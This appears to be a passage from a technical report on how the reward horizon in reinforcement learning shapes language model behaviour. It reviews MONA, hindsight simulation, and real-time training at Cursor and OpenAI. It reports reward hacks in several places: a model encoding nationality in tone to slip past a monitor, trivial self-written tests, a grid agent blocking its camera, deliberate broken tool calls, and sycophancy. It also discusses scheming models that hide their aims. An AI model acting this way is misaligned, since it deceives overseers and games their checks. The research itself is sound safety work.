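where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. No later reward flows back, which is the same as a discount of 0 between steps. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as useful. For this to hold, r_A must not depend on what the action actually leads to.

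Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments, with the same rewards for both.

A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered, and the test score counted a tenth as much as the code score. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, many with the same answer, which made it easy to write code that passed. The code scored well on the model's own tests and badly on held-out ones. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the held-out score was higher. This pattern appeared across ten random seeds.

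In Farquhar and colleagues' loan application experiment, a model rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The data were built so that the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time and the sign of their cash flow 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without nationality, even though a monitor found almost no mentions of it. The model had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced this model's performance but not that of the MONA model, which scored roughly as well as possible without that information.

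In a small grid world, the agent is meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. The researchers could vary the horizon in this environment. With an accurate forecast, a horizon of one step gave the intended behaviour, and longer horizons led the agent to block the camera. With a noisy forecast, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

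A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents explored collusion but then settled into competitive bidding under both methods. So a long horizon makes a hack profitable, but training may still not find it.

The ban on outcome information proved important. In the loan task, the researchers let a frozen copy of the decision-maker finish the episode and used the result in place of the overseer's estimate. The gradient still stopped after one step, but the model again learned to signal nationality through tone because the frozen copy responded to the signal. Even a forecast can reintroduce outcome information. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal, expect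 a high score and bid up the estimate without anyone objecting.

#### What the shorter horizon costs

If the overseer's forecast were the value function of the best possible policy, MONA would find an optimal policy. If it is the value function of a human expert, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert's. But the agent can't learn a long plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues doubt, for example, that MONA would have found move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder.

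The MONA paper does not measure how much the method reduces performance on a realistic task. In its test environments, the loss appeared only in the measured reward, which was faulty by design, so the comparison favors MONA. The paper does not recommend MONA for current systems, whose hacks developers can mostly still detect and patch. MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit inside one step, such as code that checks for the expected test inputs and returns hard-coded answers.

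A compromise is to count the rewards of the next M steps and then add the overseer's forecast. Unlike a discount, this gives full weight to rewards within M steps and none to later ones. Increasing M usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more room for hacks, but not always. In one small decision problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total reward of +91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91.

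### Rewarding simulated hindsight

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let graders see more of the consequences. They argue that people who rate a conversation as soon as it ends are rating their prediction of the outcome, which the model can influence. For example, a shopping assistant can earn a good rating by raising the customer's hopes.

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides whether to buy. A second language model then simulates what happens next, for example that the new television does not show 8K video. The grader gives a rating only after this simulation. The simulated outcome depends on the product's real features, not on what the assistant said about them, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting the prediction.

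Liang and colleagues scored the results by the customer's *true utility*. Utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase fails the customer's requirement. For a suitable purchase, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. Both rose when they trained with simulated hindsight instead.

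They then tested trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on 200 people, half of them with each model:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

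The first row shows that people could not tell the helpful model from the misleading one right after the conversation, so a trainer who looked only at that rating would have kept either. The gap in true utility is more than five standard errors, so it isn't chance. But the study used only ten scenarios, with simple requirements and prepared replies, and simulating whether a career change worked out will be much harder than simulating whether a television supports 8K.

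Simulated hindsight lets the reward depend on later consequences, though only simulated ones, much as the extra test in the bug-fixing example stood in for a year of use. It adds no tokens to the assistant's response and hardly delays the reward.

Farquhar and colleagues criticize this approach directly. They argue that showing graders the outcome invites multi-step hacks, and that it would be safer to keep the feedback forward-looking and deal with flattery by other means. A made-up example shows why the two groups reach opposite recommendations. Suppose an assistant can give three kinds of advice:

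| Advice | True worth | Grader's forecast | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Flattering | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Arranges for a later survey to come out well | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Training on forecasts selects the flattery, but training on outcomes selects the rigged survey, so the better method depends on whether the model can more easily fool the grader or corrupt the measurement. A shopping assistant today can surely fool the grader more easily, and Liang and colleagues have the stronger evidence for that case because they tested real people. The loan and camera experiments give good reason to worry about corrupted measurements when an agent takes many steps and has access to the systems that score it.

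### Rewards from people using the product

A company with a deployed model can base the reward on what its users do instead of simulating them. The delay between a response and its reward then depends on how long the company waits to observe its users.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a GPT-4o update that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier explanation, quoted in the community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT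 change over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, according to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

A thumbs-up records how the user felt about an answer when they clicked. If the user quits a job on the model's advice and regrets it in June, the thumbs-up from April stays in the data. Liang and colleagues produced this pattern of approval followed by regret in their simulated shop.

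Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model continually on the behaviour of its users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in the post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. The company serves a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, checks for regressions and releases the result. One cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, where different users get different versions, the share of edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

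Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Both hacks increase reward almost immediately, and engineers could see them in their monitoring.

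The stated delays are short:

| System | What sets the reward | Stated delay |
|---|---|---|
| RLinf's code completion | Whether the user presses Tab | at most 10 seconds |
| Cursor's Composer | How the user responds to an edit | within an hour |
| Cursor's plan for longer tasks | How the user judges a finished task | a few hours or more |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | not stated |

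The ten-second figure comes from RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open-source system, not Cursor's. Cursor's five-hour figure is the time between versions, so it doesn't extend the horizon. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome.

Composer's edits stay in codebases where it may work again, as in the tidying example. If each interaction earns only its own reward, the gradient doesn't push Composer to leave code that its next version can work with easily. Jackson and colleagues don't describe how they divide rewards between interactions, so this is a guess.

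#### Choosing versions by how people use them

The choice of which version to release can have a longer horizon than the training. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small share of users and compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It released the April update because these tests looked good, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The company doesn't say how long such tests run, or whether usage patterns include *retention*, the share of users who come back.

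If a company chose between model versions by four-week user retention, the choice would reward effects that build up over dozens of conversations, such as a user's growing dependence on the model. This would be true even if every training gradient stopped at the end of one response. The choice between versions acts as Krueger's outer loop, with people in place of a prisoner's dilemma. This selection is coarse, but it could still favor flattery, which is the kind of broad trait on which versions differ.

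The counterpart of context swapping here would be to assign each conversation, instead of each user, to a version at random. If one version made people come back, the benefit would then be spread across all the versions. But the company could no longer detect slow harms by comparing users' lives across versions, because no version would have its own users. Context swapping also failed in the recommender simulation, which is the closer analogy.

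### Does a short horizon keep a model's aims short?

People who answer yes can argue that if consequences after the first hour never affect a gradient update, training never directly rewards the model for caring about them, and it penalizes any aim that gives up reward within the hour for a later benefit. Carlsmith estimates a roughly 25% chance of scheming if developers use standard methods and diverse, long-horizon tasks to train a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. He suggests that shorter tasks may be a fairly simple way to lower the risk.

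The opposing argument is that an absence of pressure is compatible with many different aims. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. It might learn to want coins within ten minutes or to want coins for all time. If both aims lead to the same behaviour in those ten minutes, they earn the same reward, so which one the model learns depends on something else, such as which is simpler for the network to represent. Similarly, some people care about effects a trillion years away, though evolution never selected for those effects.

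The two aims lead to different behaviour if the model can spend five of the ten minutes building a machine that will mint coins tomorrow. A model that aims for coins over all time would build it and lose reward, so training would weaken that aim. Short episodes therefore work against long-range aims only to the extent that training includes such opportunities and the model takes them. Carlsmith's main worry is a model that understands it is in training and passes up these opportunities for now to keep its aim.

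Training on short episodes can also teach long-range behaviour. Carlsmith distinguishes training on long episodes from using short ones to train a model towards long-term goals, and thinks both make scheming more likely. MONA deliberately does something close to the second, since its overseer rewards steps it expects to be useful later. Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed MONA, say that it removes an incentive but guarantees nothing about the resulting policy. For example, a model that developers have given a character may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

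Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on parts of this dispute. The MONA experiments support the claim about pressure. In the test-writing task, models under both methods tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. Composer's hacks are also consistent with the claim, since they earned rewards within the short time that Cursor measures.

However, in one run of the loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality and kept encoding it in tone. They think it was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. If so, a disposition from earlier training survived a reward that pushed against it, and a long-range aim acquired in pretraining might survive training on short episodes in the same way.

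Liang and colleagues found that habits learned in short episodes carried over to other tasks. They trained only on shopping conversations, but the average score for avoiding hallucination on a separate benchmark rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight and fell to 0.43 with immediate ratings. This result concerns honesty rather than aims, but it weakens the assumption that a model's dispositions stay within the situations that produced them.

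None of these studies looked for long-range aims directly. One could train two copies of a model on the same task, one with a one-step horizon and one with a full-episode horizon. Both would then get a new task in which a small sacrifice now brings a larger benefit much later, without being asked to make that sacrifice. If the copies behaved alike, any long-range aims they showed would probably have come from something other than the training horizon. A model able to recognize a possible test could still hide its preference, so a negative result would be most convincing in models too weak to recognize one.

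## Formal definitions of effective horizon

So far in this report, *effective horizon* has meant the longest distance at which a reward can still change the probability of an earlier choice. Researchers also use the phrase, or just "horizon", for quantities that are only weakly related to that distance, so a training run can have a long effective horizon under one definition and a short one under another.

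| Quantity | What it measures | Unit | Can one compute it for a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach of credit | How far back a reward changes earlier choices | tokens or environment steps | yes, from the training settings |
| Task length | The largest number of actions in an episode | tokens or environment steps | yes, it is a setting |
| Lookahead horizon | How much search it takes to find the best next action | actions, with samples on a logarithmic scale | no, only rough estimates at chosen points |
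| Effective horizon length | How much experience it takes to tell whether a change to a model helps | episodes, tokens or time | yes, by experiment, for a given change |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead to plan when the model of the world has errors | steps | rarely, since most trainers don't plan with a learned model of the world |

The rule of thumb 1/(1−γ) describes how far credit for a reward extends. In theoretical papers, H usually stands for task length. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025), for example, uses H for the token budget.

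### Lookahead under an exploration policy

A learner that explores at random may, in the worst case, have to try nearly every sequence of actions. With A actions and T steps there are Aᵀ sequences, so most tasks ought to be hopeless. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, try to explain why reinforcement learning often succeeds anyway. They start from a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which builds a plan one action at a time:

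1. From the current state, try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, let an *exploration policy* finish the episode. This policy normally picks actions at random. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence and move to the next state.

GORP does this at T positions, for Aᵏ sequences, with m episodes of T steps each. The total is T²Aᵏm steps, which equals T² times A to the power k + log_A m. The effective horizon is that exponent for the best choice of k:

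H = minₖ (k + log_A mₖ)

Here mₖ is the smallest m that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. The first term is the number of actions to search exhaustively, and the logarithm converts mₖ into an equivalent number of actions.

Suppose a task consists of ten yes-or-no choices, with a score only at the end. If the score is 1 when all ten choices are correct and 0 otherwise, random play after a correct first choice succeeds with probability 1/512. GORP needs either hundreds of repetitions or an almost complete search, so H is about 9. If the score is instead the number of correct choices, random play gives an average final score of 5.5 after a correct first choice, compared with 4.5 after a wrong one. Six repetitions are enough to find the whole plan more often than not, so H is at most 1 + log₂6, or about 3.6. GORP needs about 50,000 simulated steps with the all-or-nothing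 score and 1,200 when the score counts correct choices.

The reward arrives after the tenth choice in both versions, so credit must be assigned equally far back. The lookahead horizon differs because random play reveals early progress in one version but almost never in the other.

The action with the highest average score under random play is not always the best one. Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed score of 0.6 or enter a room with two doors, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Random play in the room averages 0.5, so GORP takes the 0.6 when k = 1. When k = 2, it tries both doors and finds the plan worth 1.

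#### The test on 155 environments

Laidlaw and colleagues assembled BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video-game benchmark and 33 grid worlds. Episodes lasted 10 to 200 steps. They used programs to enumerate every state, up to tens of millions, so that they knew the true values. They gave PPO 5 million steps to find an optimal policy in each environment.

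| Is it optimal to pick the action with the best average result under random play? | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the environments where one step of lookahead was enough, and in 29% of the rest. Where it succeeded, the rank correlation between its training time and the estimate T²Aᴴ was 0.81. The correlation was about as high (0.77) with the training time of DQN, another common algorithm, but only 0.24 with the worst-case formula.

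Laidlaw and colleagues also describe a variant of GORP that is closer to PPO and prove that H also bounds its training time. For PPO itself, they show only a correlation between H and training time. Training-time estimates based on H can also be far off in absolute terms. For the first 50 steps of the game Freeway, they calculate that H is at most 10.2. With three actions, that implies up to about 180 million steps of training, but PPO and DQN both needed fewer than 1.5 million.

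The evidence on *reward shaping*, which adds intermediate rewards without changing the best policy, is weaker. Across 77 shaped grid worlds, the predicted and actual changes in PPO's training time correlated at only 0.48. For DQN, the correlation was 0.35, but a simpler measure that ignores rewards beyond a fixed window reached 0.70.

#### Environments with randomness

GORP memorizes a list of actions, which doesn't work if the same action can lead to different states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, therefore define a version that doesn't refer to GORP:

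H̄ = minₖ (k + log_A(1/Δₖ²))

The gap Δₖ is the smallest difference in value, over all states, between the best action and the next best, when the agent plans k steps and then acts at random. Total reward lies between 0 and 1. The gap is squared because detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many samples. In the ten-choice example, H̄ is 10 when all the choices must be right and about 7.6 when the score is the fraction that are right.

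Their algorithm, SQIRL, explores at random and trains a neural network to predict the resulting returns, so it can generalize to states it has not seen. They tested it on versions of BRIDGE in which the previous action repeats 25% of the time. PPO solved 96 of the 155 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve. These figures somewhat overstate SQIRL's performance, because the researchers searched for the best k and m in each environment.

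### A pretrained model and 100,000 possible tokens

GORP can use any exploration policy, and for language the choice of policy matters more than any other part of the definition. Random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 would essentially never form a correct 1,000-token solution, so random play can't help identify the best first token. A pretrained model might finish correctly 30% of the time after one first token and 20% after another, and sampling a couple of hundred continuations of each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

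Experiments in games give this some support. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO in 82 BRIDGE environments from policies pretrained on human play or on similar environments. They report that H, recalculated with the pretrained policy as the exploration policy, predicted the change in PPO's training time well.

The size of the vocabulary makes H hard to interpret. Adding 1 to H multiplies the search by the number of actions, which is 100,000 for a model with 100,000 tokens. Suppose the best next token raises the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points over a near-synonym. Telling them apart takes around 10⁸ continuations of each, so H = 1 + log₁₀₀,₀₀₀(10⁸) = 2.6. The search needs 10¹³ continuations to choose one token, even though H is only 2.6.

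Real training avoids most of this sampling because it only has to raise the success rate, not find the optimal token, and because the model it samples from usually gives substantial probability to only a few tokens. A version of H for language should probably count only plausible tokens and accept a nearly optimal policy. It would still leave out generalization, which Laidlaw and colleagues list as a limitation of their deterministic definition. For example, a language model that learns to check its units on one problem may do so on thousands of others.

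Nobody seems to have calculated the lookahead horizon of a language model task. An exact calculation requires the value of every state, and each possible text is a state, so there are far too many to evaluate. One could estimate gaps at chosen positions by sampling continuations, a method the TPPO experiments used to test critics.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) is the nearest theoretical work, and it studies a related quantity called *coverage*, which is roughly how much probability the pretrained model already gives to good responses. It treats the model as a source of samples and relates the resources needed for exploration to coverage. Suppose a solution takes ten decisions and the model makes each one correctly half the time. A complete correct solution appears once in 1,024 samples, while the right choice at any single decision appears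 once in two. The paper proves that, under extra assumptions, exploring in several turns can make the running time depend on the coverage of tokens instead of whole sequences. The proofs apply to a simplified model in which a token's score is a linear function of fixed features.

### Experience needed to compare two models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on forecasting transformative AI uses the term *effective horizon length* for the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to a model helps. Cotra used it to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model as capable as a human brain. If each useful update requires more experience, the whole training run does too.

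Suppose a coding agent passes its tests half the time, and a small change to its weights raises this to 52%. Detecting the improvement at two standard errors takes about 5,000 episodes of each version, or 100 million tokens per version at 20,000 tokens per episode. If the change raises the pass rate to 70%, about 50 episodes and a million tokens per version are enough. The reward arrives equally late in both cases, so Cotra's quantity depends on noise and the size of the improvement as well as delay. One can measure it for a language model, but the result holds only for a particular kind of change at a particular stage of training.

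Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, isolated the effect of distance between action and reward. Their model saw a random handwritten digit at each step and got an immediate reward of 1 for naming it correctly. Its answers had no effect on later digits, so the ideal discount was 0. Hilton et al. still trained it with λ = 1 and γ = 1 − 2/(h+1), for values of h from 1 to 256. When h was above 1, each answer also got credit for later rewards that it hadn't influenced. The reward-response function χ was nonzero only at distance zero, so these later rewards added only noise.

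They show that the variance of the gradient is then approximately

Σ + Π · (h + 1/h − 2)

where Σ is the noise in the task itself and Π is the noise from crediting unrelated rewards. The bracket comes from the squares of the discount weights, γ² + γ⁴ + …, which add up to a quarter of it. At h = 1 the bracket is zero. For larger h it is close to h − 2, so the variance grows along a straight line that does not start at zero. A trainer can offset twice the variance with twice the batch, so the number of samples needed should also have the form a + bh.

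In the experiments, the number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on the training digits closely followed such a line, though the fit was worse for large models and short horizons. Extending the horizon therefore requires little extra data while the fixed part a dominates, but at long enough horizons, doubling the horizon doubles the data needed.

Hilton and colleagues also found that the best model size grew as a power of the compute budget across their environments. A longer horizon mostly increased the budget at which a given size was best, and had little effect on the exponent. For a model of the same size, compute-efficient training took about 2,000 times longer on the strategy game Dota 2 than on the digits with h = 1. They consider horizon length a plausible cause, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

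The digit task needs no exploration, because a random guess is right a tenth of the time and nothing depends on earlier choices. This limits what one can infer about agents. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites these results to support adapting an agent's turn limit to its competence. They seem to be weak support, since Hilton and colleagues changed only the discount, in a task with no episodes to shorten. The smooth growth of the best model size with compute may not be general either. When Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents on the survival game Craftax, the best size did not always increase.

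### Planning with an inaccurate model of the world

In 2015, Nan Jiang and colleagues proved that when an agent plans with a model of the world estimated from limited data, using a smaller discount factor than the true objective's can produce a better policy, as judged by the true objective. A short planning horizon ignores some real consequences, but a long one lets model errors accumulate over more steps. The best horizon balances these two effects and grows as the model improves.

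Suppose action A earns 1 immediately, while action B earns nothing now and has no later benefit over A. The planner has to estimate that later benefit, and its estimate has a standard error of 0.02 per step. With γ = 0.99, the later steps have a total weight of 99, so the standard error of their combined value is about 2, and the planner wrongly chooses B about 31% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the total weight is 9, and the planner almost never makes this mistake. But if B instead earns an extra 0.05 at every later step, that benefit is worth about 5 at γ = 0.99, and a planner with γ = 0.9 will usually still choose A.

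Language model trainers don't usually plan this way, and within a response the next state is always known. The result resembles the argument for setting λ below 1, except that errors in a critic make a longer estimator horizon better, as noisy forecasts did in the MONA grid world.

### Learning from outcomes instead of steps

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares *process supervision*, which gives feedback on every step, with *outcome supervision*, which gives only the total reward for each episode. Many researchers have assumed that long tasks need process supervision, which is expensive to collect. The paper studies learning from a fixed set of n recorded episodes, produced by some earlier policy.

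Their method fits a reward for each step so that the rewards in an episode add up to its recorded total. A standard algorithm then trains on the fitted rewards. The error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of reward functions considered, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of the new policy's visit frequency to the old policy's.

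The fitted rewards could be wrong in ways that cancel out, such as by being too high early on and too low later. Jia and colleagues show that this can't happen much at states that appear often in the data. If several paths lead into a state and several lead out, the error on each path in must cancel the error on each path out. All the paths in must then have nearly the same error, which limits ranking mistakes.

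Outcome supervision therefore needs at most a power of H times as much data as process supervision. But for a fixed error, the bound on n grows as H³, so a task ten times as long could need a thousand times as many episodes.

Measuring coverage by state also loses its main advantage for text. Suppose the old policy made ten two-way choices at random and the new policy always makes the right one. If the state records only which choice comes next, C = 2. If the state contains the whole history, the new policy always reaches a final state that the old one reached once in 1,024 episodes on average, so C = 1,024. A language model's state is everything written so far, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their measure then essentially becomes coverage of whole responses. Outcome supervision still compares well with process supervision under the theorem, but both may need enormous amounts of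 data.

How large C gets depends on the starting model. If the model already answers correctly 30% of the time, a policy that reproduces only its correct responses has C = 1/0.3, or about 3.3, whether the responses are 100 or 10,000 tokens long.

#### Turning outcomes into rewards for steps

Some developers estimate rewards for individual steps by sampling continuations. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage under any policy works as a step reward, while Q, the expected return after the action, can lead to a worse policy.

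Suppose an agent chooses between two routes. Route A always succeeds if the agent makes the right final choice, but the policy used for the estimates makes that choice only 10% of the time and otherwise fails. Route B succeeds 60% of the time whatever the agent does next. The same policy picks each route half the time, so its overall success rate is 35%.

| Best plan on each route | True success rate | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
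|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 1.0 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65 |
| Route B | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

Training on Q favours route B because it counts B's good prospects at both steps. Each advantage measures only the change in prospects, so the advantages along a route sum to its true success rate minus 0.35, which ranks the routes correctly.

#### Where the equivalence fails

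A learner trained on recorded episodes does not have to find good ones itself. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that must explore, and proves that feedback on each step can then have a fundamental advantage over feedback on outcomes alone. Some reward structures that make exploration easy with step rewards no longer help when the learner receives only outcome rewards.

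Noise in the outcome also matters. A proof in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses H-step tasks in which one action at each step is better by Δ, but the learner sees only one label per episode, either 0 or H, whose expected value equals the episode's total reward. Changing one action shifts the probability of the high label by Δ/H. By a rough calculation, detecting this shift takes around H²/Δ² episodes, compared with 1/Δ² if each step had its own noisy 0-or-1 label, which is 2,500 times as many for 50 steps. A label equal to the exact total reward would be much more informative.

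### When a long horizon is expensive

The most pessimistic estimates, such as the one in *h1*, assume that the agent earns no reward unless every step is correct. In *h1*, step j succeeds with probability qⱼ = pσⱼ, where p is the model's reliability on a single problem and σⱼ is its reliability at skills needed only at that depth, such as keeping track of earlier results. The success rate s for the whole task is the product of the qⱼ. With one terminal reward and a batch of N episodes, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient is proportional to N · s.

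If each step succeeds 90% of the time, extending a task from 50 steps to 100 lowers the success rate from 0.5% to 0.003%, and getting an equally clear gradient requires a batch about 200 times as large. The curriculum avoids this because the earlier steps already work when training reaches a new one. For a final success rate of 50% over 50 steps, each step must succeed about 98.6% of the time. The required batch is then proportional to the inverse of the remaining per-step error rate, so doubling the length of the task only doubles the batch.

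The experiments chained grade-school problems so that each answer fed into the next, with a reward only for the last answer. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved 82.8% of single problems. Independent errors would give 68.5% on chains of two, but it solved only 35.1%, which suggests that chaining requires additional skills. After training with equal compute, accuracy was:

| Training data | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
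|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.06 | 20.07 | 3.57 | 0.00 |
| Single problems only | 37.14 | 21.43 | 3.87 | 0.00 |
| Chains of five only | 43.36 | 20.41 | 1.49 | 0.00 |
| All lengths mixed | 12.66 | 2.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Length rising from one to five | 58.51 | 36.39 | 9.82 | 2.22 |

The curriculum clearly worked best, and it helped even on chains longer than any in training. The comparison with mixed lengths is less convincing. That run did much worse than the untrained model on chains of two, so something other than sparse rewards may have gone wrong.

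*Long-MDR* (2026) applies similar reasoning to research agents that work with text and images. Its training starts with a small budget of tool calls and expands to 75 turns as the agent improves. When training started with the full budget, the agent often lost track of the question in early episodes and then took a long series of poor actions. Extra turns at that stage used more compute without producing more successes.

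Longer answers add much less to the compute needed for training if the success rate stays high. A model that solves 30% of its problems with 10,000-token answers gets useful feedback from most groups of eight attempts, however many of those tokens were routine. The compute needed also stays moderate if partial progress raises the final score, as in the example that counted right choices, or if a skill learned on short tasks carries over to long ones. It grows exponentially when success requires many separate decisions, the starting model is unreliable at each of them, and the reward gives no credit for getting most of them right.

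## Working out the horizon of a given training run

To find how far credit reaches in a particular run, one needs its launch command, the code that builds and scores the transcripts, and a few saved trajectories with their rewards. One also needs the version of the training library, because any setting missing from the command takes that version's default.

1. Find where episodes begin and end. Look for the condition that ends an episode and for the value the code assigns to the state after the last action. In OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, for example, a multi-turn episode ends when the developer's environment code marks it as done. If the state after the last action has a value of zero, nothing later counts. If the code puts the critic's prediction there, as Verlog does after eight turns, predicted rewards from beyond the cut still enter the estimate. Without this step, it is easy to mistake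 a batch of eight turns for an episode, or fifty separately scored turns for one long task.

2. Write out the return. List the task score, any rewards at intermediate steps, the length and format penalties, and the KL penalty if it is part of the reward. Note when each one arrives, and whether the discount applies per token or per step. This requires the reward code, because γ alone can mislead: if the trainer scores every turn separately and never adds the scores up, the horizon is one turn even with γ = 1. Clipping matters as well. OpenRLHF by default limits raw rewards to between −10 and 10, so a result scored 30 earns no more than one scored 10.

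3. Compute the credit weights by distance. With generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the weight at distance l is (γλ)ˡ. For a long trajectory the weights add up to 1/(1−γλ), and when γλ is close to 1 they halve about every 0.69/(1−γλ) units. A length-adaptive λ also requires the lengths of real trajectories. It is worth testing the code directly: add 1 to the reward at one position in a saved trajectory, keep the critic's predictions fixed, turn normalization off and recompute the advantages. The change at each earlier token is its credit weight. This catches mistakes about units, such as a λ meant for each step that the code applies to each token.

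4. Check the critic's target and accuracy. When λ = 1, the critic's errors add noise but no bias, so this step matters mainly for smaller values. Find the λ used for the critic's own targets, then compare its predictions with observed rewards separately at each part of the trajectory, because an average over positions can hide a weak spot. In the mathematics runs of *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a critic that could see the reference answer explained 97% of the variance in rewards at the last token, while one without it explained 53%. Near the start of a response, the two did about equally well. Without this check, one can't tell whether a short estimator horizon does any harm.

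5. Locate the KL penalty. If it is in the reward, later divergence enters an action's advantage with the weights from step 3. If it is in the loss, each token pays only for its own divergence. Note the coefficient β and the estimator (K1, K2 or K3) as well. An engineer who overlooks the penalty may blame the reward's horizon for a lack of change in early tokens that the penalty is actually holding in place.

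6. Account for masking and truncation. A credit weight of 1 has no effect on a token that the loss leaves out. Besides tool output, trainers may leave out truncated responses, groups with identical scores, and tokens whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote them. Then find out how many trajectories hit a limit and what score they get. OpenRLHF can multiply a truncated response's reward by a factor between 0 and 1, but this does nothing if the reward is already 0, as it usually is for an unfinished answer. A negative setting replaces the reward instead, for example with −0.5. Skipping this step can lead to a claimed reach of 64,000 tokens in a run where no answer that long ever earned anything.

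7. State what the reward depends on. Name the last event that can change it, and use the test code or the grader's instructions to find out whether the grader tries to predict anything later. Ask, too, how the developers choose which version to release, since that choice can reward slower effects than training does.

### Defaults in three libraries

These are the defaults in three open-source training libraries, according to verl's *Config Explanation* (updated on 1 October 2026), the guide to OpenRLHF 0.10.2, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, which documents the TRL library around version 1.6:

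| Library | γ | λ | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 1 | 1 | off, in both the reward and the loss |
| OpenRLHF | 1 | 1 | in the reward, with β = 0.01 |
| TRL's GRPO trainer | not used; equivalent to 1 | not used; equivalent to 1 | off; in the loss if switched on |

With these settings, the final reward reaches every token of an episode in full. None of the three uses the λ of 0.95 that Yuan and colleagues described as a usual default. TRL also has a PPO trainer, which Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* describes as subtracting the KL penalty from the reward. The λ for a run with that trainer is best read from the run's configuration, since it may not match the table.

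Other settings can affect the horizon more than γ and λ. The sample configuration for verl limits responses to 512 tokens, so a single-response run that keeps this limit has an objective horizon of at most 512 tokens.

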